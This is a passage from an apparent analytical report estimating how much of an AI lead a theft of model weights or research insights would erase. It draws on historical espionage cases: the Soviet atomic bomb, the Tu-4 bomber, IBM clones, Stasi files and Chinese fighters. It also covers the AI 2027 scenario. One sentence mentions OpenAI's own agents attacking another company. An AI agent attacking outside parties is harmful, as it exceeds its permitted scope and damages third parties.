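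| Incident | Length of access | What it reached | What it did not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, 2023 | Unknown | Discussions of products and technology | Training data and algorithms, as far as is known |
| Anthropic models, April 2026 | About two weeks | Use of restricted models | Weights |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | About a day | Main code repository | Weights |
| Recorder at OpenAI, September 2026 | About two days | Executive conference room | No known access to code or weights |

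None of these four is a known case of persistent compromise by a state, but three reached places where insights might be found. That fits RAND's view that insights are harder to protect than weights. Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but people have to discuss insights to use them.

### Quiet collection or one large theft

A thief with lasting access still needs chips to turn stolen insights into models. By the earlier lag formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by seven to ten months even if both have the same algorithms, so insights alone would not let a thief catch up with a leader that has much more compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without the chips, data or engineers to use an insight could still sell it to someone who has them.

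Developers can also limit what any one intruder sees. At the fourth of RAND's five security levels for insights, a company would divide its research into sealed compartments so that no single insider could collect it all. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed that this would work better than simpler measures but would slow research. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the slowdown.

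The other limit on lasting access is discovery, which can end the access and usually leads the developer to look for other intruders. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, after the Hacktron intrusion and its own agents' attack on another company. A developer could also leave a discovered spy in place and feed them false results. That would especially hurt a thief with few chips, who would waste them on experiments that could not work.

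Copying terabytes of weights is easier to notice than reading notes, so a thief may have to choose between taking the weights and continuing to collect insights. Dean forecasts that if China stole the leading American weights, the US government would learn of it within a month and help the developer tighten its security. One way to compare the options is to add up, month by month, the lag that each removes. In the earlier example, stealing the weights removes four months of lag at first and none four months later. That is an average of two months of lag over four months, for a total of eight. Stolen insights remove two and a half to three and a half months of lag, but only after the thief has trained a model with them. If that takes six months, the total for insights overtakes the total for weights after eight or nine months.

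The average APT1 intrusion lasted longer than that, so a patient thief who expected to keep access for as long would do better to collect quietly. A thief who needed one capability immediately, or expected the developer to discover the intrusion soon, would take the weights. A spy agency could also do both, reading the leading developer's notes for a year to learn which model was worth having, then copying that model and losing its access.

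A thief might keep some access even after the developer tightens security. In Dean's forecast, China steals a model's weights in early 2027 and the developer responds by restricting its networks and staff, but one Chinese spy remains at the company until August.

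## How many years espionage saved nuclear weapons programmes

Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built it. This is the most closely studied theft of a leading technology, because historians have read many of the records on both sides. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949. Most estimates put the time saved by spying at one to two years. If they are right, the Soviet Union would have been 61 to 73 months behind without spying, so the spies erased between a fifth and a third of the American lead.

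### What the spies passed on

The first important document to reach Moscow was the MAUD report, a secret British study which concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. It arrived in October 1941, and Moscow did nothing with it for a year, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead it, read the report that autumn and decided that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

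The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain sent to work on the American project. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, the method that the United States later relied on to enrich uranium. That August he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In June 1945 he gave a courier a description and detailed diagram of the plutonium bomb (MacKenzie, *Knowing Machines*, 1996).

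David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, also gave the Soviets sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive charges, and the British physicist Allan Nunn May gave them uranium samples. Historians identified another spy in the Manhattan Project, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). A Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*.

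One of the most useful facts in this material was that plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of atomic bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material at another down a gun barrel. Plutonium from a reactor contains plutonium-240, a form of the element that releases neutrons by itself and starts the chain reaction too early, so most of the material never explodes. Los Alamos discovered this in the spring of 1944, and that July it abandoned the plutonium gun and turned to *implosion*, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Holloway says the problem was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to test.

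Soviet designers were already working on their own bomb when they received Fuchs's documents, but they decided it was safer to copy the American one. Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Khariton's 1946 specification described a bomb built like Fat Man, the one dropped on Nagasaki, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. The finished bomb differed from it only in small ways. In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested its own design, which was lighter and more powerful.

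### Where one to two years comes from

In November 1950 Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave one of the first public estimates when he said that Fuchs alone had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. He added that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make a bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". This is evidence of how much Fuchs could give away, but not of how long Soviet physicists would have needed to work it out themselves.

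*Soviet Atomic Espionage*, published in April 1951 by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that four people had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee based this on the American programme, which it thought would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945.

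This is a reasonable way to estimate how much work the secrets could save, but a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. The United States had plenty of uranium and an undamaged industry, so a lack of knowledge was more likely to hold it up. The committee also counted the wrong turns that the Soviet Union could avoid, such as two of the three American methods of enriching uranium. But the Americans had pursued all three at once, so the wrong choices wasted more money than time. One of the four people was Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled east in September 1950, a year after the first Soviet bomb. The committee admitted that he might not have passed on anything before he fled.

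Holloway's history, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), is the usual source for the estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. A profile by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives his view more loosely, as "months or even years". Holloway thinks Soviet physicists would have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly. He bases this on what they could do by themselves. In 1941, Khariton and a colleague had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of nuclear material, which was the right order of magnitude.

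The Soviet designers tested a bomb of their own design 25 months after the copy, which provides a rough check. If they had never seen the American design, they might have had their first bomb around then. It might have come later, because they learned a great deal from making the copy, or earlier, because the copy took up people who would otherwise have worked on their own design. Two years is therefore a plausible upper end of the range, though not a firm limit.

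Khariton credited the spies with less. According to MacKenzie, he said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work" and that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) wrote *The Khariton version* in response to former intelligence officers who claimed most of the credit for the bomb, so both groups had reputations to defend. Kurchatov wrote to a senior official during the war, before this dispute, that espionage let his team bypass many laborious phases of the work.

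The two physicists' accounts can both be right. The Soviet designers learned from Fuchs's diagram which bomb to build and gained confidence that it would work, so they could drop some of the alternatives. They still had to check every part, partly because the documents could have been a trap and partly because Soviet factories had to make the parts. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from, so many of them believed they were solving the problems for the first time.

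Western surprise at the Soviet bomb probably made the spies look more important than they were. In 1945 many Western politicians and officers expected the Soviet Union to need many years to build one, according to The New York Review of Books. A bomb in 1949 therefore seemed to need a special explanation. In Moscow it looked late, because Kurchatov had at first promised a bomb for 1947. He missed that date by about two years despite having the American design all along.

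### The slowest step

The main reason for the delay was a shortage of plutonium. A bomb needs both a design and nuclear material, and a country can work on the two at the same time. If the design is ready on date *D* and the material on date *M*, then, leaving out final assembly:

date of the bomb = the later of *D* and *M*

Stealing a design makes *D* earlier but does not change *M*. It therefore saves time only if design would otherwise have been the slowest step, and only up to the point where another step becomes the slowest.

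*Soviet atomic bomb project* dates the start of the first Soviet production reactor to mid-1948 and the separation of the first plutonium metal to mid-1949. The test followed within about two months, so no design could have brought it much sooner. How much time the stolen design saved therefore depends on when the Soviet designers would have finished their own.

| When a Soviet design would have been ready without the theft | First Soviet bomb without the theft | Time the stolen design saved |
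|---|---|---|
| End of 1948 | August 1949 | None |
| August 1950 | August 1950 | 1 year |
| September 1951 | September 1951 | About 2 years |

The discovery about plutonium-240 helps to choose between these rows. Los Alamos tested an implosion bomb a year after abandoning the plutonium gun, and some of its staff had been studying implosion before that. If the Soviet physicists had found the problem when their production reactor started in mid-1948 and then worked as fast as Los Alamos, they would have finished a new design in mid-1949, just as the plutonium arrived, and the theft would have saved no time. At half that speed, they would have finished a year later. Half the speed seems more likely, because Los Alamos had perhaps the most talented group of physicists ever assembled. This suggests that stealing the design saved about a year, or more if the Soviet team would have needed several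 attempts.

The spies also passed on information about making nuclear material, which could have brought *M* forward. This probably did not have a large effect on enriched uranium, which the Soviet Union did not produce until 1951 even though Fuchs had described the best method. The effect on reactors is less clear. Nunn May knew some of the problems the Americans had overcome in building theirs, but neither he nor the Soviet engineers left an estimate of how much that knowledge helped.

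Espionage could not supply the Soviet Union with uranium ore. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough of it, and they found the large deposits in eastern Germany only in 1946. A Soviet mission to defeated Germany had already found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) also describes uranium as a serious constraint for the Soviet Union, though most of the other powers obtained it fairly easily. The captured uranium may have saved about as much time on that reactor as the stolen design saved on the bomb.

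By 1951 the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people, and about half of them were mining or looking for uranium. Hundreds of thousands more built and ran its plants. Engineers had to shut down the first production reactor for a time because of faults that no spy could have prevented. The project grew this large because of public news, the bombing of Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made a project of perhaps a thousand people the country's first priority. As with GPT-3, proof that something could work did more than any of the details to get a follower started.

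A stolen design can also be bad. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union set up two groups to study such weapons, only one of which saw the stolen material. The other group, which included Andrei Sakharov, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested first, in August 1953. American physicists eventually abandoned the idea Fuchs had passed on.

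### Know-how that documents leave out

Besides documents, Britain had the knowledge of more than twenty members of its wartime mission who had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. When Britain began its own bomb project in 1947, they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to reproduce the American bomb without repeating the work. Even so, Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952.

MacKenzie's explanation comes from "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons", a study he wrote with Graham Spinardi. *Explicit knowledge* is anything people can put into words or symbols, such as a diagram. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain.

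The British team could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but did not know how to make all the parts. Nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The explosive charges that focused the blast shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944, planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to work on both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 worked on the weapon.

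Soviet engineers had similar trouble. Khariton first asked for 70 people for the weapons laboratory, but it needed many times that number. In 1948 the laboratory had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy, because the scientists knew too little about manufacturing.

It is tempting to measure the value of a stolen design by comparing how long each country took. MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

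| Country | Start | First test | Years | What it had from an earlier bomb programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing, as the first |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Former Los Alamos staff and their manual |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known bomb design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Limited Soviet data and equipment |

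Britain had the most help but took as long as France, which apparently designed its own bomb. However, the countries differed in money, urgency and access to uranium, and France started later, when more was public. British ministries also refused to release skilled staff. MacKenzie warns against using these dates to judge how long a design takes, because every country in the table had to produce its nuclear material at the same time. Still, the dates show that having a design was never enough to make the rest of the work quick.

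The study's other evidence for tacit knowledge is weaker. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needs five years to become useful, and one had tried and failed to put the knowledge into a textbook. But some of them wanted to prevent a nuclear test ban, which gave them a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests also all worked, which suggests that a capable country can recreate the missing know-how if it has time and a large staff.

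### Pakistan's stolen centrifuges

Pakistan's best-known theft was of technology for enriching uranium, the slowest step in making a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that helped develop *centrifuges*, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with their designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

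Enrichment took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to Ord. The wartime programmes tried centrifuges and gave up on them. After the war, small teams made them work with fairly minor design changes, and the new centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other enrichment methods. A few stolen centrifuge drawings could therefore spare a country years of development and most of the cost of an enrichment plant.

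Even with Khan's stolen centrifuge designs, Pakistan first enriched uranium only in 1978 and did not have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb until about the mid-1980s. It had to obtain the parts abroad in secret, then build thousands of centrifuges and keep them spinning without breaking. No estimate of the time saved is as well grounded as those for the Soviet Union, but the designs probably saved years, because they replaced development work on enrichment, the step that held Pakistan up.

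American officials also said that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb China had tested in 1966. Pakistan reportedly still took several years to master implosion. If it was short of enriched uranium during those years, the trouble with implosion may not have delayed its bomb at all, and the Chinese design may have saved it less time than it seemed to.

### How far the comparison reaches

Fuchs's papers were closer to algorithmic insights than to weights. They described how to make a bomb, and the Soviet Union then needed four years to make one, whereas stolen weights are already the finished product. MacKenzie observes that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, while recreating tacit knowledge may be as hard as creating it was. Weights are like the program, so a thief does not have to recreate the skill that went into training them.

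A stolen model should therefore erase more of a lead than a stolen bomb design did, at least at first. In the earlier example, the theft saves the follower four months of a six-month lag, or two thirds, compared with a fifth to a third in the Soviet case.

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium and plutonium, since no spy can copy them. But a shortage of chips mainly limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model, whereas the Soviet Union could not build even one bomb until it had mines, a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium.

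A bomb built from a stolen design in 1949 could still destroy a city ten years later, however much American bombs had improved, but a competitor soon loses most of the benefit of a stolen model. Copying the American bomb also forced the Soviet Union to create an industry and train thousands of people, who produced a better bomb within about two years. Someone who only runs stolen weights gets no such practice in training a model.

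## Copied aircraft, computers and factories

The Soviet Union still needed years to produce plutonium after it stole a bomb design. In other industries, theft helped some copiers much more than others, partly because some already had factories that could make what they copied.

### A bomber copied part by part

On 29 July 1944 an American B-29, the most advanced bomber of the war, made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Two more landed there that year and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union kept the aircraft, and in June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

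Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second for reference and flew the third. They measured, weighed and photographed every part, worked out what it was made of and assigned a factory to reproduce it. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium to American thicknesses, so the engineers recalculated each piece's strength for metric thicknesses. Their copy, the Tu-4, still came within 1% of its target weight. The project involved more than 900 factories, institutes and other organisations, and more than 100,000 components, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*.

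The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin ordered it. The B-29 itself had first flown about 25 months after the US Army ordered prototypes from Boeing, so copying the aircraft took almost as long as creating it. The time saved depends on how soon the Soviet Union could have built a comparable bomber of its own. Tupolev already had a design similar to the B-29, the "64", according to the Federation of American Scientists. He thought it could surpass the B-29 in range and payload, and he considered the copying foolhardy.

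But the 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Copying probably saved little time on the airframe and much more on electronics, such as the computers that aimed the B-29's guns by remote control. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its atomic bombs for many years, but a saving of a few years seems more plausible because Tupolev was already developing a comparable bomber.

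The Soviet Union succeeded in copying the B-29 largely because it already had a strong aircraft industry. Its factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and a Soviet engine descended from them was powerful enough for the copy, the Tu-4. But the Tu-4 came into widespread use only around 1949, five years after the B-29 first saw combat, and by then Boeing was flying a jet bomber.

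### First into the air, second into service

In the 1960s Soviet agents collected documents on Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. Tupolev's bureau first flew its rival, the Tu-144, on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde's first flight. Western newspapers called it "Concordski" because it looked so similar. The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because airliners designed for that speed tend towards a similar shape, and the Tu-144 had a different wing and engine placement.

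The Soviet lead did not last. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, and the model did not start carrying passengers until November 1977, 21 months after Concorde. Passenger service ended the following June after 55 flights, while Concorde flew until 2003. One reason was that the Tu-144's first engines had to burn extra fuel in their exhaust to hold supersonic speed, which Concorde's did not. Espionage may have saved some months before the first flight, but it did not give the Soviet Union a successful supersonic airliner.

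### IBM's computers

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union and its allies decided to build compatible machines, which they called Ryad, and the first appeared in about 1972. By then IBM had introduced its next family, System/370, and Ryad machines modelled on it followed in about 1977.

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the Soviet ministry that built large computers asked the KGB in the mid-1970s for material to help copy IBM's computers. It wanted technical documents, dated 1974 or later, on three System/370 models, and information on IBM's new projects. East Germany also copied IBM, and by 1973 a factory in Dresden was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

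Copying IBM's design let Soviet users run the large stock of programs that already existed for IBM's machines, but it also led Soviet planners to cut back several of their own lines of computers. Soviet factories struggled to make the components. They copied American chips so closely that their version of Intel's 8080A processor carried much of the original part number. According to the American report, such copying would get harder, because engineers copying a complex chip had to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master the manufacturing process. The report also predicted that the gap in microelectronics would widen.

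The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up* identifies supercomputers and fast magnetic disks as the worst Soviet hardware weaknesses. Copying probably gave Soviet users a compatible family of computers years earlier than they would otherwise have had one. But the first family was about eight years behind IBM and the second about seven, so copying did not bring them much closer.

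### How officials counted the years saved

The 1985 report also contains the best-known official claims about what Soviet espionage saved. The US defence secretary released it without naming its author, but Robert Gates, then the CIA's head of analysis, strongly implied that his agency had written it. In a cover letter, released as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates, 1985), he told a contact that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

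The largest claim is that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet industry about five years in developing a new radar for its own fighters. Other documents saved two years of research on fuses for bombs and shells. The CIA thought Western technology could shorten a weapon's development by up to two years if the project was well advanced, and by up to five if it was at an early stage.

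These figures came from the Soviet Union. Weapons designers sent requests for Western technology to the VPK, the commission that ran the arms industry, and the VPK passed them to the intelligence services. Each year the ministries evaluated what they had received, and the VPK reported the total savings to the country's leaders. The United States and its allies obtained this information directly, though the report does not say how.

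That makes the claims better informed than an American guess would be, but every organisation involved had a reason to exaggerate. Designers wanted more Western documents, and the KGB wanted credit for finding them. The CIA acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but judged these estimates conservative. American officials were using the report to argue for tighter export controls.

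The five-year figure describes one of the most successful projects in the report. Western technology benefited more than 5,000 military projects a year in the early 1980s, but it shortened or eliminated phases in only about 1,000 of them. It more often improved a weapon's quality than sped up the work.

Saving years of research did not necessarily produce a weapon sooner. The CIA found that the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons "remains about the same". The designers had used what they learned to build more sophisticated weapons. Even after the research was done, a weapon typically needed another five to 12 years before deployment, according to a 1983 American estimate released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. The "five years" for the fighter radar is therefore closer to work avoided than to time saved in the sense used here.

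### Two decades of East German spying

The most careful measurement comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses a database of the scientific and technical information that informants in the West sent to the Stasi, the East German security service. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall and contains 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Each item has a date, a source and keywords describing its contents.

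The two economists used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. They then tested whether an industry that received more information, relative to its output, caught up faster with its West German counterpart over the next three years. They measured *total factor productivity*, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They allowed for the size of the original gap, patent applications on both sides, and lasting differences between industries.

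A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi might have sent more spies to industries where the West was about to pull ahead. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis in two ways, first using only the flow of information expected from informants already in place in 1970, and then using the information lost when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the original one. The Stasi's information did not predict how 18 other countries did against West Germany, as one would expect if only East Germany had received it.

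The main result in the early version of the study was that an extra 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation) narrowed an industry's productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points, according to the Barcelona School of Economics summary *The benefits of industrial espionage*. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) gives the published version's figure as 7.3 points.

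*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that, over the whole period, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower without the spying. In other words, spying made it about 15% higher (American Economic Association, *Stealing trade secrets*, 2020). An earlier version of the study, from 2017, implied that it would have been only about 6% lower, so the estimated effect depends a good deal on the method.

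Neither version gives the gain in years, but it can be roughly converted. If productivity grows by 2% or 3% a year, a 15% gain equals five to seven years of growth, and the 2017 estimate equals two or three. East Germany needed about 20 years of spying to gain that much, so by the larger estimate, each year of spying gained it roughly three or four months.

Most of the benefit came from a small part of what the Stasi collected. It rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items rated average had no measurable effect. The ratings were imperfect, though, since low-rated items also appeared to help a little.

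Industries close to the West German level gained the most. The estimated effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps was about 12 times the effect in the quarter with the largest gaps, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the stronger industries could make better use of what they received. In the formula for time saved, a weak industry has a large *R* because it would take a long time to catch up alone, but its absorption time can be even longer.

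East Germany's computer and electronics industry received far more stolen information than any other, but still fell further behind West Germany's. In the 2017 version, West German productivity in the industry rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Without espionage, it would have reached an estimated 6.6 times. Part of the difficulty was how long the thefts took. In November 1986, the head of the Carl Zeiss works in Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered the important material between May and September 1988, when Japanese companies were already mass-producing such chips.

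Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents afterwards. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 simulation suggests that, without the spying, East German inventors would have done more research and offset about a quarter of the loss from not spying. An estimate that ignored this would overstate what the spying achieved. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, especially in a planned economy, but the historian Kristie Macrakis, drawing on the Stasi's files, similarly argued that stealing technology took resources away from creating it.

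East Germany was an unusual case because Western embargoes kept it from buying much of what it stole, and few countries have placed so many informants in a rival's companies. A Chinese AI developer can already download models, hire engineers and read published research, so stolen information would add less to its knowledge than it did to East Germany's.

### What the victims lost

In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) studied 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies to measure the effect on the victims. China was the beneficiary in 80% of the full data. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been. Companies targeted by spies who failed to pass anything on showed no such decline, which is good evidence that the thefts caused it.

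The thieves' gains are harder to find. American exports in the affected industries fell by about 40% over a decade, but Chinese exporters did not visibly take a larger share of the world market. The evidence on exports is weaker than the evidence on companies, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed.

A company that cuts its research by 40% after a theft loses some of its lead even if the thief learns very little. American Superconductor was an extreme case. A leading AI company is less likely to lose ground this way, because Kao and Tadepalli found the losses mainly in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer.

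### Have weapons become too complex to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, argue that the advantage of copying has largely disappeared. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was struggling to match American jet fighters. They attribute the difference to an exponential increase in the complexity of weapons, and conclude that imitation "no longer saves time or money".

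They dispute the "advantage of backwardness", the common assumption that a country can catch up cheaply by using what the leader has already discovered. A modern fighter combines so many systems that a small fault in any of them can ruin the whole aircraft. Their 2019 article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, notes that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with one engine, such as the American F-35. For software, they use a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence. A program of a million lines would therefore have 5,900 defects, and engineers need long experience to find the ones that matter.

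In 2016 the Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft. The Diplomat's *Without Foreign Military Tech, Where Would China's Military Be* (2016) reported evidence that two Chinese stealth fighters, the J-20 and the J-31, depended on American information, but it also called both significant engineering breakthroughs. The J-31 first flew in 2012, almost six years after the F-35. Nobody has shown publicly how much the stolen data shortened that gap.

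China could not copy the engines. The J-20 entered service in 2017 and at first relied on Russian engines. Stolen drawings can show the shape of a turbine blade, but the manufacturer still has to make blades that survive extreme heat for thousands of hours. Gilli and Gilli also named aircraft software among China's weaknesses.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), and events since then have given its critics more evidence. China began fitting its own engines to the J-20 in about 2021. The J-35, a fighter developed from the J-31, reached the Chinese forces in about 2025, ten years after the F-35 entered American service. China has also flown two new tailless combat aircraft designs that are not copies of anything in American service.

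This progress makes complexity look more like a delay than a permanent barrier. It does not prove that theft helped, since China also spent heavily on its own industry. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, a paper for a commission of the US Congress, credits the improvement in Chinese weapons to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen.

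Gilli and Gilli's argument also has a gap, because a country can save time by copying and still be far behind. If matching the F-35 would have taken China 15 years without stolen data and took ten with it, the theft saved five years. To show that copying saves no time, they would have to estimate how long China would have taken without it.

Germany had a ship similar to Britain's *Dreadnought* in service within about three years because its shipyards, steelworks and gunmakers were already close to Britain's standard. Even so, its first such ships used older piston engines instead of *Dreadnought*'s steam turbines. The contrast with China may owe as much to the industry each country started with as to the century in which it was copying.

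### Complex to make, simple to duplicate

Gilli and Gilli's argument is about things that a thief has to build. Weights are also complex to make, but a thief gets them finished, after the developer has fixed many of their faults. The nearest equivalent for the B-29 would be a machine that could make finished copies of the first bomber to land at Vladivostok.

Greater complexity in a fighter therefore raises *R*, the time a follower would need to develop an equal aircraft alone, but it also raises *A*, because the thief has to manufacture everything in the stolen drawings. In a model, it raises *R* much more than *A*. If frontier models become harder to develop but remain about as easy to run, a theft will save more time.

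Their argument still applies in part to chips, which correspond to the engine, although Chinese developers already have some chips that can run very large models. It applies fully to the next model, which the thief would have to build itself.

### Why copiers stayed behind

The table compares the dates when each original and the follower's version came into use, except for IBM's computers, which are dated by their announcement. The years behind are the gap that remained after any help from espionage, so they do not measure how much time espionage saved.

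| Original | Follower's version | Years behind | What the follower could already make | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 | Tu-4 | about 5 | Airframes and a suitable engine | Electronics |
| Concorde | Tu-144 | about 2 | Large aircraft | Efficient supersonic engines |
| System/360 | First Ryad family | about 8 | Computers of its own design | Reliable components |
| System/370 | Second Ryad family | about 7 | Copies of the previous family | Advanced chips and disks |
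| F-35 | J-35 | about 10 | Airframes | Engines and software |

Copying helped most where the thief already had most of the industry it needed. The Tu-4 fits this pattern, and so does the East German evidence, which covers many industries and is much stronger than any single case. A leading Chinese AI developer is in a similar position to Tupolev in 1945, because it already trains and runs large models and its engineers can start work on a stolen one immediately.

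The two Ryad families illustrate how a policy of copying keeps a follower behind. A follower that waits for each original and then copies it trails by at least the time it takes to make the copy, and the leader's next product is usually on sale by then. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would remain dependent on Western innovation, but it blamed weak incentives, bureaucracy and secrecy. Copying may have been a symptom of those problems as well as a cause of the lag.

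Copying has also helped countries take the lead. Glitz and Meyersson cite a history of how the United States became the leading industrial power partly by taking inventions from Europe, along with skilled workers who could run and maintain the machines. Those workers helped American industry do more than copy Europe. The risk for a follower is that copying replaces its own research, as it partly did in East Germany.

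A thief with lasting access to a leading AI developer would face the same danger. If it cut back its own research because stealing was easier, losing that access would leave it more than six months behind.

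## What analysts estimate a theft would save

Very few analysts have put a number on how much of a lead a theft would erase. Many more say only that the lead would vanish or that the thief would catch up. These claims are hard to check because a "vanished" lead could mean a gap of zero months or two. The numbers are also hard to check because there is no publicly confirmed theft to compare them with.

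The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the matter as open. Its unanswered questions include how likely Chinese projects are to obtain American weights, how often espionage has succeeded in comparable industries, and whether the American advantage in computing power is enough to keep the lead.

Many of the phrases analysts use come from arguments about other questions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no country can count on a decisive lead in AI, partly because rivals can "always catch up" by stealing weights if they are skilled enough to use and improve them. Taken literally, "always catch up" is too strong, because a thief that needs two months to absorb a model is at least two months behind when it starts using it. But the argument only requires the thief to get close enough to deny the leader a decisive advantage, and a two-month gap might be small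 enough for that.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece written to win government help for AI companies, puts China seven to 10 months behind. It warns that stolen models could bring China "long-term technological parity" but doesn't estimate how long parity would take. RAND's phrase about years of progress refers to stolen insights, not weights.

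### A theft followed month by month

The fullest estimate is in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The speeds in the table are multiples of the rate of algorithmic progress without AI.

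| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | OpenBrain's research speed | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Uses its model Agent-1 for research | 1.5 | Could steal Agent-1 |
| Mid-2026 | Improves Agent-1 | No figure | About 6 months behind, starts to pool its chips |
| January 2027 | Has a stronger model, Agent-2 | 3 | Has spies inside OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | Keeps Agent-2 private | 3 | Steals Agent-2 |
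| March 2027 | Develops Agent-3 | 4 | Gets Agent-2 running efficiently |
| June 2027 | Has automated most of its research | 10 | No figure |
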